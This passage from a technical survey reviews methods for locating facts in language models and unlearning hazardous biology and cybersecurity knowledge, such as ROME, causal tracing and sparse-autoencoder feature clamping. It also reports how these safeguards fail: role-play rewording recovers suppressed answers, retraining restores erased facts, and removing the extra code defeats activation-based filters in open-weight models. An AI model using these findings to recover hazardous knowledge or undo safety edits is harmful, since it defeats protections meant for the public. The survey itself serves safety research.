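where the star marks a corrupted input. In the example this is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The noise cost the model 0.80 in total, so restoring this one spot brought back 62.5% of the loss. IE stands for "indirect effect", a term from causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate step. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes causal tracing as essentially this analysis applied to a model's internal states.

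The researcher repeats the last run for each combination of token and layer, which means 480 restorations for a ten-token prompt and a 48-layer model. Averaging the results over many facts produces a grid that shows where restoration helps most.

A high value on that grid can reflect work done in earlier layers. If the researcher restored the whole residual stream at layer 20, the restored vector contains everything that layers 1 to 20 wrote, and the decisive contribution may have come from layer 5. Restoring only the output of one MLP narrows this down, but that MLP may have been using something an earlier layer supplied. In a variant called severed causal tracing, the researcher restores a clean state while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. If the restored state now helps much less, it had been working through those MLPs. All of these measurements concern activations, so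 they do not directly test claims about what the weights store.

### ROME and the case for mid-layer MLPs

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to use activations to find which weights store a fact. They traced facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and found a strong effect in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name ("Tower", in the example above). They took this to be where the model retrieves facts about the subject, and edited the weights there to confirm it.

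Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one matrix in one MLP. Let $a$ be the list of firing strengths of that layer's neurons, and let $W$ be the matrix that turns them into the MLP's output $Wa$. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) gives the update as the addition of a rank-one matrix, meaning the product of a column vector $u$ and a row vector $r^{\top}$. The new output is

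$$(W + u\,r^{\top})\,a = Wa + (r \cdot a)\,u .$$

The editor chooses $r$ so that $r \cdot a$ is 1 when the model has just read "Eiffel Tower" and close to 0 for other subjects. If the editor wants the model to place the tower in Rome, the vector $u$ is the difference between the output that would do this and the layer's current output. The edited layer then adds $u$ when the Eiffel Tower comes up and almost nothing otherwise. The edit changes each neuron's output vector in proportion to the matching entry of $r$, so editing a single fact can involve small changes to most of the layer rather than a change to one Eiffel Tower neuron.

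Meng and colleagues tested edits at many layers and tokens and found that they worked best at the last subject token. At that token, edits to the middle layers held up best when the prompt was reworded, with a peak at layer 18, and did the least damage to unrelated facts. This matched the tracing results well. Ordinary fine-tuning did much worse on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. It taught the model the new answer every time, but the model then got nearly 90% of questions about neighbouring subjects wrong, as if the new answer applied to them too. Meng and colleagues concluded that they accurately understood both where and how models store facts.

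A successor called MEMIT could soon edit up to 10,000 facts, and researchers began routinely using tracing to choose where to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, for example, traced a two-layer toy model, found higher scores for the first MLP, and aimed its edits there.

### The 2023 reply

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact helps an editor choose the right layer. They found that the tracing results only very weakly predicted how well edits worked.

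They considered whether they had picked the wrong kind of edit. Where the old fact is stored might matter little for writing a new one but a good deal for erasing it. So they repeated the analysis for several other editing problems, each closer to what tracing measures. They tried erasing a fact, reinforcing a fact the model already knew, and pushing the model's answer back to the one it gave for the noisy input. In the variant closest to tracing, they trained the model to produce the true answer even when given the noisy subject. Tracing remained a very weak guide to where to edit in every case. The erasure result matters most for anyone hoping to remove hazardous knowledge, because knowing a fact's location should have helped to erase it.

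These findings can look like a flat contradiction of ROME, but both can be right.

ROME's match between tracing and editing is a match between averages. Averaged over a thousand facts, the trace can peak at layer 18 and edits can also work best near layer 18, even though the traces for many individual facts peak elsewhere. If edits at layer 18 work about equally well for all of these facts, then tracing a particular fact doesn't help an editor choose a layer. In that case, ROME would have found a good general place to edit without finding where each fact is stored.

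The other reason is that an edit can override a fact while leaving it intact. For example, if layer 20 adds 2 points to the score for "Paris" whenever the model reads about the Eiffel Tower, an editor could change layer 6 so that it adds 5 points to the score for "Rome". The model would then answer "Rome" and the edit would count as a success, even though layer 20 still adds its 2 points for "Paris". Such an edit can work at any layer, as long as later layers use its output. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer is a good place to write to the stream, but not that the old fact was stored there.

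The difference hardly matters to a developer correcting an outdated fact, but it does matter for removing dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model, because this kind of edit leaves the knowledge in place.

### Finding the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agreed with much of this criticism but thought that researchers had been locating the wrong components. They argued that a model answers a factual question in at least two steps. First, some MLPs look up the fact, adding information about the subject to the residual stream. Later attention heads and MLPs then extract what the question asks for and turn it into an answer. Methods that score components by their effect on the output tend to favour the extraction components, because these are closer to the output and many facts share them. Disabling them stops the usual answer but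 leaves the fact in the residual stream, where other components could still extract it.

Guo and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models, Google's Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. Their main dataset lists 1,567 athletes and which of three sports each one plays. To find where a model looks up the sport, they trained probes to read it from each layer's activations. They picked the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply, reasoning that the model must be adding the information there.

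This wouldn't work for CounterFact, a more varied dataset whose answers don't fall into a few classes. There they worked backwards from the output, first finding the components that affected the answer directly, which they took to be the extraction mechanism. They then identified the lookup as the MLPs that affected the answer mainly *through* that mechanism. Both datasets required a good deal of manual analysis, which narrowed the lookup to a set of MLP layers, a much coarser location than a single neuron.

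They then fine-tuned only the chosen components to make the following loss small:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{injection}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{SFT}} .$$

The first term rewards a false answer, such as saying that a basketball player plays baseball. The second preserves the other facts in the dataset, the third preserves performance on general text, and the $\lambda$ values set the balance. The baselines used the same training on components chosen by causal tracing or by a faster approximation of it, on random components, on all the MLPs and on the whole model. The number of trainable parameters was the same for lookup, tracing and random components, so that no method could do better just by changing more of the model.

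The clearest results come from edits to facts about 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes. Guo and colleagues trained the edits on one sentence format, then tested them with multiple-choice questions about the same athletes. Only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully, and they beat the other methods by more than 40% on how often the model chose the new answer.

They also tested whether the old facts would come back by retraining each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. One athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, so if the model improves on the second half, some of the old knowledge probably survived the edit. As much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after lookup edits. The 20% may overstate what was left, because with only three sports to choose from,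 some right answers would come from guessing.

Probes gave similar results. In models edited with output-based methods, probes on the early layers could still read the edited athletes' original sport almost perfectly. These models still encoded the right answer while producing the wrong one, like the model in the earlier example that still adds its points for Paris. Probes were least able to recover the original sport after the lookup edits.

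Guo and colleagues also tested which weights each method tends to change by letting an optimiser switch off individual weights, without retraining any. With output-based methods, or with no restriction on location, it switched off a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. Disabling extraction is apparently the easier way to change an answer, so an optimiser will tend to do that unless a researcher prevents it. This may help explain why knowledge so often survives unlearning, although facts about athletes are a narrow base for such a general claim.

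Lookup edits were shown to be more durable only in this task. On CounterFact, retraining restored almost none of the original facts whichever components the team had edited, so the test could not distinguish the methods. Lookup edits still did best on multiple-choice and reworded questions and caused slightly fewer errors on similar facts. In another task, the team edited all the athletes in one sport at once, for example making every basketball player a golfer. Most methods then performed about equally, though lookup edits did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. The retraining test was uninformative here because a model that relearns that half of the players play basketball can reasonably guess that the rest do too.

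That last task is arguably the closest to the weapons problem, since a hazardous area of virology is a body of connected facts rather than 16 unrelated ones. It is also the task where careful localization helped least. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Yihuai Hong and colleagues aimed unlearning at the MLPs that contained leftover traces of knowledge and found no practical method that removed those traces.

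*Mechanistic Unlearning* is still the best reply to Hase and colleagues. It confirms their finding for output-based tracing, which often did no better than training the whole model and sometimes did worse. But it shows that a location can be useful if the researcher understands what the components there do.

### Facts spread over many neurons

Finer-grained work suggests that, even within a set of layers, a fact isn't confined to a few neurons. Shone and Dunlap, discussed earlier, also traced how models recall facts by switching off neurons and checking whether the answer changed. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, and they found that the model recalled facts through several paths.

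The neurons involved were still readable, and generally represented concepts related to the fact. By analogy, one might expect the Eiffel Tower to involve some neurons that contribute "France", others that contribute "Paris" and others for famous towers. On this account, a model recalls a fact more by combining many related associations than by looking up a single entry. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes it easier to see how a fact could have several routes, since neurons far apart in the network can add much the same concept to the stream.

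This helps more with understanding a model than with editing it. A researcher who can see which neurons push towards an answer has a fairly detailed account of how the model reached it, but most of those neurons also affect other answers. Switching off the "John" neuron described earlier to make a model forget the name of the password-cracking program, for instance, would also weaken its knowledge of the New Testament. Removing every neuron that supports a hazardous fact would remove part of the support for many harmless ones, while removing only a few would probably leave the model able to recall the hazardous fact.

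The problem may also be worse for some facts than for others. Guo and colleagues suspected that the facts in CounterFact are stored in different parts of a model, so they edited 64 of them in four batches of 16, each at its own location. The edits were slightly more robust than when they edited all 64 together, which is weak evidence that no single region stores all the facts.

### Redundancy and self-repair

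Ablation can also give misleading results when a fact is spread over several routes. Suppose two components each add 3 points to the score for "Paris", while the rest of the model favours "Rome" by 2. Paris leads by 4. If a researcher ablates either component alone, Paris still leads by 1 and the model answers correctly. Each component therefore scores zero on the necessity measure introduced earlier, with $M$ as accuracy. If the researcher ablates both, Rome leads by 2, so the two components together were essential even though the separate tests suggested that neither mattered.

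Restoring activations has the opposite weakness. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, restoring either one to a corrupted run brings back the whole effect, so each appears to account for 100% of the fact. If the model needs both, restoring one alone may bring back nothing, so neither appears to matter. The values on a tracing grid are therefore not shares of a fact. Testing components in pairs would catch the simple cases, but a layer with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, and a fact may have more than two routes.

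In these examples the backup was active all along. Self-repair is a stronger effect, in which other components change what they do after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. Write $d$ for what the ablated component contributed directly and $c$ for the extra that the others now contribute. The researcher observes

$$\text{measured effect} = d - c .$$

If removing a component takes away the 3 points it added, but a later component then adds 2 more points than before, the measured effect is only 1 point. The researcher would underestimate the removed component's contribution by two thirds.

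Later layers read the residual stream, so an ablation changes their input as well as the final sum, and their response can offset part of the loss. For example, a neuron that fires weakly when the stream already points towards "Paris" may fire strongly when it doesn't. A simpler cause is normalisation. Most transformers rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it and again before the output. If an ablation shortens the stream from length 10 to length 8, the rescaling makes everything that remains 25% larger, including any other contributions to "Paris". This offsets part of the loss even though no component has learned to act as a backup.

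Further training can restore more than self-repair does during a single run. It can strengthen a weak route until that route produces the answer on its own, which is one reason researchers often include a retraining test when they test unlearning.

### What evidence of exclusive storage would look like

Before claiming that a fact is stored only in one place, a researcher needs to rule out that the location is an artefact of the method. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that such artefacts are more common than one might think. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to human emotions, because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. Méloux and colleagues report that interpretability methods, including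 causal ones, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They propose treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a claim about storage, these could include a neighbouring set of layers as well as the random parts of equal size mentioned earlier.

Showing that nothing remains elsewhere is harder and requires the earlier comparison with a model that never learned the fact. The cleanest design would use invented facts. A researcher could train two small models on the same text, but add to one model's training data the names of about 200 imaginary bakers and the city where each opened a shop, chosen at random from four cities. The researcher would then find the weights that seem to hold these facts and disable them all together, since testing them one at a time would miss redundant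 routes.

If the storage claim is right, the disabled model should do no better than its uninformed twin however the questions are worded, even when they give the city and ask for the baker. Probes trained on some bakers should also be unable to read the other bakers' cities from its activations. The researcher would then teach both models the cities of 100 bakers and test them on the other 100. The uninformed twin should score about 25%, which is chance. If the disabled model also scores about 25%, that is good evidence that the facts were in the disabled weights. A score of 45% would show that a good part of them had been stored elsewhere. Assigning the cities at random prevents a model from working out one baker's city from another's, the problem that spoiled the retraining test on whole sports. The disabled model should also match its twin on general text and on questions about real bakers.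 Otherwise, it might be failing only because disabling the weights damaged it more generally.

Guo and colleagues did several parts of this, including the changes of question format, the probes, the random controls and the retraining on half the facts. They didn't have an otherwise identical model that had never learned the athletes' sports, and few researchers who study ordinary pretrained models have one. Making one for a large model means leaving out every document that supports the fact and paying for a second full training run.

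## Can switching off features remove hazardous knowledge from a small model?

Researchers who use feature maps for unlearning usually check whether WMDP scores fall towards chance while scores on other subjects hold up. This is a simpler test than comparison with an uninformed twin model. By this test, several methods now work on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but it is less clear how much the feature map contributes to these results.

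### The common recipe

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. A researcher runs the model on a forget set and a retain set and records how strongly each SAE feature activates on each token. The researcher then picks features that activate much more on the forget set, suppresses them, and measures accuracy on WMDP and on a general test such as MMLU.

Suppose a researcher wants a model to forget how to bake bread, and uses bakers' manuals as the forget set and Wikipedia as the retain set. A "sourdough" feature fires on 4% of the tokens in the manuals and almost never on Wikipedia, so it is a good candidate for suppression. A "temperature" feature fires on 6% of the tokens in the manuals but also on 2% of those in Wikipedia, and suppressing it would affect how the model handles weather reports and chemistry. A researcher who excludes features that fire on more than 1% of the retain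 set would therefore not suppress it.

The usual way to suppress a feature is to clamp it. If $h$ is the residual stream at some token, $f_i(h)$ is the current strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and $c$ is the value the researcher wants, then the new stream is

$$h' = h + \big(c - f_i(h)\big)\, d_i .$$

This moves the stream only along $d_i$, and it keeps the part of the activations that the SAE can't reconstruct.

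For example, let $h = (5, 2)$ and let the sourdough feature have the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The stream extends 4.6 along that direction. The encoder subtracts a constant of 1.6, so the feature's strength is 3. Setting the feature to zero adds $-3 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ and gives $(3.2, -0.4)$, which still extends 1.6 along the sourdough direction. Clamping the feature to −20 adds $-23 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ and gives $(-8.8, -16.4)$, which is about 3.5 times as long as the original vector and points in a quite different direction. A strong negative clamp therefore both deletes a concept and gives the later layers an input unlike those they normally receive, and either effect could lower a test score.

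### The 2024 starting point

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, made an early attempt to remove hazardous biology knowledge in this way. They used the chat versions of two small open-weight models from Google, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B. Before any intervention, Gemma 2B answered 560 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions correctly (44.0%). Some of these must have been lucky guesses, so the team kept only the 172 questions that the model got right in all 24 possible orders of the four options.

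The first test used one feature, which fires on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation, and one question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. Lowering it to −5 changed little. The probability started to fall between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. The feature never rose above 10.88 on the WMDP text examined, so the clamp that worked was nearly twice as far from zero as any value observed there.

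Zeroing may fail because other features, or the part of the activations that the SAE misses, carry enough of the same information, which would fit the evidence on redundancy. The confident wrong answer under clamping isn't quite what one would expect from a model that had lost the fact. Such a model should guess, getting about 6 of the 24 orderings right without consistently favouring any one wrong option. The clamp turned the right answer into a wrong one in 19 of the 24, while for other features and questions the number ranged from 2 to 24. Farrell and colleagues noted that an intervention might destroy information or replace it with different information, and they could not tell which would be easier or more desirable.

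One feature affects only some questions, so Farrell and colleagues next clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. This lowered WMDP accuracy about as far as RMU did. It reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but harmed its prediction of ordinary web text less. They concluded that either SAEs or the way researchers intervene on them would have to improve a good deal before the approach could compete with fine-tuning.

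After RMU, Gemma 2B chose option A on 62% of questions in these tests, up from 25%. This is another reason not to treat a score near 25% as proof that a model is guessing because it knows nothing.

### Intervening only when the subject comes up

Farrell and colleagues clamped a feature at any token where it fired, whatever the text was about. If a feature for natural selection fires once in a history essay, the clamp disturbs the essay. Later researchers tried to intervene less often.

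Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, worked with the base version of Gemma 2 2B, before chat training. They compared hazardous biology with ordinary biology, which favoured features specific to the hazardous part. Farrell and colleagues had used Wikipedia text for the retain set. Khoriaty and colleagues' first method, Clamp Prime, clamps a feature only when its activation exceeds a small threshold. With five features clamped to −300, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 29.9% on WMDP biology and from 57.1% to 55.2% on four unrelated MMLU subjects.

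A second method, Refusal Clamp, uses the selected biology features only as a trigger. When one of them fires, the method clamps a different feature, labelled as relating to refusal, to −500. This gave the lowest WMDP score, 27.2%, and the largest drop on the MMLU subjects, to 53.5%. Removing biology knowledge is a poor explanation for this result, because the method does not change the biology features. Pushing a refusal feature far below zero should, if anything, make a model less likely to refuse. The simplest explanation is that a large enough push in any of many directions will ruin the answer, and that the biology features mainly served to detect the subject.

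RMU reached 31.5% in the same comparison, with no loss on the MMLU subjects. Khoriaty and colleagues combined forgetting and retention into one score. Refusal Clamp scored 0.82, RMU 0.81 and Clamp Prime 0.80. These differences are small, and the team acknowledged that the comparison slightly favours their own methods on biology-related subjects, because they trained RMU with Wikipedia text as the retain set.

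*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) presents Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), a method that uses the whole prompt to determine whether to intervene. DSG ranks features by their average squared strength on the forget set relative to the retain set. Muhamed and colleagues prove that squared strength is proportional to how much zeroing a feature would change the model's output, under assumptions that include the feature having the same effect in every context. Because the proof is also about zeroing, which did almost nothing in the bat example, the main evidence for this ranking is its test results. It lowered WMDP accuracy by a further 8% on average compared with the selection rule of Farrell and colleagues.

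For each prompt $x$, DSG then calculates

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which any selected feature fires}}{\text{number of tokens in } x}$$

and clamps the selected features, at every token, only if $\rho(x)$ is above a threshold. The team set the threshold so that about 95% of Wikipedia passages fall below it. If that threshold were 0.20, a 60-token question with 21 triggering tokens would score 0.35, and DSG would intervene. An essay of 600 tokens that mentions natural selection twice would score about 0.003, and the model would process it exactly as before.

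Muhamed and colleagues tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on the 522 WMDP biology questions that it originally got right in every order of the answer choices. They tuned each method to make the model forget as much as possible while keeping at least 99% of its original MMLU accuracy. The model still answered 59.2% of the questions correctly with the method of Farrell and colleagues, 50.0% with RMU and 29.6% with DSG. When they clamped the same features as DSG but without first checking the whole prompt, strong clamps lowered both WMDP and MMLU accuracy. So the prompt check accounts for much of the reduction in side effects.

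In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) monitor features instead of clamping them. Their method, ARIA, summarises how often and how strongly each feature has fired so far, including in the first 64 tokens of the response. A linear classifier uses this summary to predict whether the model is producing something from the forget set. If so, ARIA replaces the response with "I don't know."

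ARIA reduced accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from about 32% to 0.00% in both models tested, Gemma 3 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. MMLU accuracy fell by 1.4 points in Gemma and 0.5 in DeepSeek. The WMDP scores are far below chance because the models declined to answer, so they do not measure how much hazardous knowledge the models retain. Li, Duan and colleagues accurately describe ARIA as access control over an unchanged model. They also prove that leakage is at most proportional to the share of hazardous cases the classifier misses, assuming that the replacement response leaks nothing. The same bound would hold for any filter, with or without an SAE.

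Another of their tests uses TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, which does provide an uninformed model for comparison. A statistical test compared how this model and the one treated with ARIA rate right and wrong answers. The *p*-value was 0.0001, so the treated model was easy to tell apart from one that was really ignorant. None of the rival methods had a *p*-value above 0.04.

### Changing the weights

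All the methods above leave the weights as they were. Three other groups used features to decide how to change the weights.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) modified RMU in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*. Their method, SSPU, picks RMU's random vector from the directions of the features that respond least to the forget set. It also penalizes weight changes outside the directions of the features that respond most. The method is intended to move activations in a direction irrelevant to the forget set while keeping the weight changes relevant to it.

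On the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, SSPU cut accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 37.6% to 23.9%, while RMU, which trained the same weights, cut it to 27.1%. MMLU accuracy was about equal after the two methods, at 55.6% for SSPU and 56.0% for RMU, down from 56.8%. SSPU preserved slightly more of the model's ability to solve school mathematics problems, scoring 42.1% to RMU's 39.8%, down from 43.8%.

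Wang and colleagues also provide the clearest example of how much damage feature steering can do. They pushed the model's activations strongly against the direction of a single feature for cyber threats while the model ran. At a strength of −200, the cybersecurity score fell to 29.9%, but MMLU accuracy also fell to 35.8% and the mathematics score to zero. At −500, MMLU accuracy was at chance. When the team reworded the cybersecurity questions, for instance as role-play, the model steered at −200 got between 33% and 42% right, about what the original model had scored on the ordinary wording.

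*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026), presented at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, tries more directly to make the change permanent. It first selects the features that fire on many more tokens in the forget set than in the retain set, then drops any whose total strength isn't also much higher in the forget set. It then fine-tunes the model to suppress the remaining features on hazardous text. Other terms in the loss keep the activations on ordinary biology close to their original values and the model's writing coherent. After training, the model runs without the SAE.

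On Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 68.3% to 30.9%. MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point, and accuracy on school and college biology questions fell from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU lowered WMDP biology accuracy less, to 34.5%, and did more damage elsewhere, reducing MMLU accuracy to 59.5% and school and college biology accuracy to 67.8%. The fluency of the model's writing on related topics, which another AI model graded from 0 to 2, fell from 1.24 to 0.77 under CRISP and to 0.56 under RMU. But on Gemma 2 2B, RMU lowered the biology score slightly more than CRISP did, though with more damage elsewhere. On cybersecurity questions with Llama, CRISP lowered accuracy more than RMU but also reduced MMLU accuracy by 2.3 points, while RMU didn't reduce it.

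CRISP changes weights, but it doesn't establish which weights held the knowledge. The training can use any change that suppresses the chosen features. It might erase the information, or only teach the model to represent it in a form the SAE doesn't detect. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some of the knowledge may remain in distributed representations.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to claiming to have found where a model stores a concept. Its method, PISCES, applies the SAE to the weights themselves. An SAE trained on an MLP's output can also break each neuron's fixed vector into features, because the output is a weighted sum of those vectors. If a neuron's vector contains a lot of the "Harry Potter" feature, that neuron helps write the feature into the residual stream.

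The team found the relevant features by checking which words each feature makes the model more or less likely to produce, then reviewing the candidates by hand. They edited only the neurons whose vectors contain a large amount of one of these features, compared with the neuron that contains the most of it. For each of these neurons, they set the feature to a negative value and rebuilt the vector. They left the other neurons unchanged because every rebuilt vector contains a small error, and these errors would add up across a whole model.

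Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on concepts such as Harry Potter and guns, with 50 open-ended questions for each. On the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the edited model kept 14.3% of its original accuracy on the erased concept, compared with 21.8% after RMU and 15.0% after ELM, another fine-tuning method. The margins of error overlap, so the improvement in forgetting is modest. PISCES preserved more of the model's other knowledge, keeping 84.1% of its accuracy on similar subjects and 97.2% on MMLU, compared with 77.2% and 92.3% for RMU. The team also reports that concepts erased with PISCES were harder to restore by retraining.

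PISCES chooses features by the words they promote, so it could have the weakness that Guo and colleagues found in output-based methods, which tended to miss the stored fact. Its retraining results are some evidence against that. It may not do as well on a field of virology as it did on Harry Potter, which has distinctive names, because hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology.

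### How the results compare

| Method | Model | What it changes | WMDP accuracy (%), before → after | General accuracy (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp Prime | Gemma 2 2B | Activations | Biology: 58.6 → 29.9 | 57.1 → 55.2 (four subjects) |
| Refusal Clamp | Gemma 2 2B | Activations | Biology: 58.6 → 27.2 | 57.1 → 53.5 (four subjects) |
| DSG | Gemma 2 2B, chat | Activations | Biology: 100 → 29.6 (selected questions) | 100 → 99.3 (selected questions) |
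| ARIA | Gemma 3 1B, chat | Response | Cybersecurity: 32.2 → 0.0 | 35.9 → 34.5 |
| SSPU | Gemma 2 2B, chat | Weights | Cybersecurity: 37.6 → 23.9 | 56.8 → 55.6 |
| CRISP | Gemma 2 2B | Weights | Biology: 55.3 → 29.7 | 46.3 → 46.3 |
| CRISP | Llama 3.1 8B | Weights | Biology: 68.3 → 30.9 | 61.2 → 60.3 |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods. DSG starts from 100% because its test includes only questions the model reliably got right, which is a harder set to forget than one where many of the correct answers were guesses. ARIA's score comes from written responses, so the model can decline to answer, whereas tests that compare the probabilities of the four options always produce a choice. The general scores also come from different sets of questions, and even the unmodified versions of Gemma 2 2B range from 46.3% to 57.1%.

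How researchers tune the methods matters at least as much. RMU, which is in all of these comparisons, left Gemma 2 2B's biology accuracy at 27.8% for Ashuach and colleagues, 31.5% for Khoriaty and colleagues and 50.0% for Muhamed and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions, but Muhamed and colleagues also allowed RMU to lose no more than 1% of MMLU accuracy, while the version that reached 27.8% had lost 3.5 points. A method can look much better or worse depending on how much damage researchers accept. CRISP's evaluation is among the more careful here, because the team tried 200 settings for each method, chose between them using half of the questions and reported results on the other half.

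Several of the general tests also leave out the subjects most at risk of damage. Khoriaty and colleagues and Muhamed and colleagues report their biology results alongside results on MMLU questions about history, geography, computer science and human ageing. A method that disabled all of a model's biology knowledge could still score almost perfectly on these questions.

### Hosted and open-weight models

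An intervention on activations is extra code that runs alongside the model. A company running the model on its own servers can adjust the threshold in an afternoon, add a new topic without retraining, or turn the intervention off for a vetted laboratory. Prompts that don't trigger it get the same response they would get without it. The overhead also seems low, at least for small models, since Li, Duan and colleagues measured almost no increase in memory or response time.

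Switching off features doesn't help once someone has downloaded the model, because they can run it without the extra code. Khoriaty and colleagues call removing that code trivial and say their approach requires closed weights. Farrell and colleagues likewise see theirs as potentially useful only where people access the model through a developer's interface.

SSPU, CRISP and PISCES produce an ordinary set of weights, so every copy of the model includes the change. They are therefore the only candidates for an open-weight release among the methods discussed here. However, the developer has to accept any effect the change has on the model's responses to all other prompts. In this literature, "persistent" means that the edit stays in place when someone copies the model, which is a weaker claim than saying the knowledge is gone.

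### What the feature map adds

RMU lowers WMDP scores to a similar level without a feature map, and so does a newer method that works while the model runs. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports lowering Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.9% to 58.1%, after tuning little more than the choice of layer and the strength of the intervention. A feature map could still be worth having if it led to less damage for the same amount of forgetting, which can be tested by replacing the chosen features with random ones.

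Farrell and colleagues tested a version of this by keeping the biology features as the trigger but clamping a randomly chosen feature in place of each one. This worked much less well than clamping the biology features themselves on Gemma 2 2B, which suggests that the specific directions matter, but it worked just as well on the older Gemma 2B.

*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* contains the most thorough test, using LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained the model to shrink its activations along 64 directions in each of three layers. The directions came from features chosen for their response to cybersecurity text, from randomly chosen features, or from a random number generator.

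| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 64.6 |
| Random directions | 32.4 | 62.2 |
| Random SAE features | 30.2 | 61.7 |
| Selected SAE features | 26.8 | 60.3 |

Switching off the selected features lowered the cybersecurity score the most, and the gap between them and random directions is too big to be noise. It also lowered general accuracy on MMLU the most. For each point of MMLU accuracy lost, the model lost about 3.8 points on cybersecurity with the selected features and about 4.4 with random directions. This comparison is slightly unfair to the selected features, because a score gets harder to lower as it approaches chance. Still, the directions chosen with the map affect the model's performance in general, not only on cybersecurity. The empty responses mentioned earlier were also about equally common with selected features and random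 directions.

In three training runs, weaker suppression of the selected features worked no better than suppressing random directions. In a later single run with a new SAE, suppressing the selected features caused 2.4 points more forgetting than a random control at about the same MMLU accuracy. However, the model gave valid answers to only 72% of a small sample of cybersecurity prompts, compared with 88% for the control.

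The paper suggests that selection might fail because researchers choose a feature that fires mostly on the forget set, but then suppress its direction. Where directions overlap, ordinary text may have a large component along that direction even when the feature is inactive, so the direction may not be specific to the topic even if the feature is.

The evidence for the map is better where researchers used it to recognise a subject. Muhamed and colleagues ran a version of DSG without any forget or retain text. They searched a public database of feature labels for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity", took the 20 best matches for each, and still got better results than RMU in their comparison. Methods based on examples can't do this, so searching labels could be useful when a developer has no suitable collection of hazardous text or doesn't want to assemble one. However, the researchers tried several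 thresholds and reported the best, and features for biology in general will flag a lot of harmless biology.

A map also lets people check what a method responds to. When ARIA wrongly blocked harmless questions, Li, Duan and colleagues traced several of the errors to features for a style of response, including one that fires on openings such as "The correct answer is". The forget set contained many such openings, so the classifier had partly learned to recognize how answers were phrased. Feature labels can also mislead. Among the features that CRISP selected for hazardous biology, one was labeled as being about flowers and another about financial crises. Ashuach and colleagues found that the first also fires on text about viral replication and the second on text about poisoning and terrorism. Someone who picked features by label would have missed both, and suppressing them may affect what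 a model writes about flowers and financial crises.

The strongest evidence that a map of features can make removal more precise is probably from ordinary biology, where Llama 3.1 8B lost 2.7 points with CRISP and 9.1 with RMU. That comparison doesn't isolate the map's effect, because the two methods' loss functions also differ in other ways. Repeating CRISP with random features would show how much the choice of features matters. For DSG and ARIA, the equivalent test would be to replace the SAE with a plain probe trained on the same text, since probes have often detected hazardous prompts at least as well as features have.

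## Is the knowledge gone after removal, or only hidden?

When WMDP appeared in March 2024, Alexandr Wang, who was close to the project and then chief executive of Scale AI, said in TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge* that a low enough score made it "very likely" that a system was safe. After unlearning, whether a low score indicates safety depends on why the score fell. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that covers thirteen unlearning methods, points out that for methods that change the weights, a model's answers to held-out questions are taken as sufficient evidence of what it still knows.

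Suppose three models once knew that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but all three now score about 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions about capitals, no better than chance, for different reasons. In the first, training has erased the link between the two names from the weights. The second still computes "Canberra" in its middle layers, but its last few layers suppress that answer before it reaches the output. The third also retains the link, but some neurons now fire so strongly on any text about geography that later layers can't get anything useful from the residual stream.

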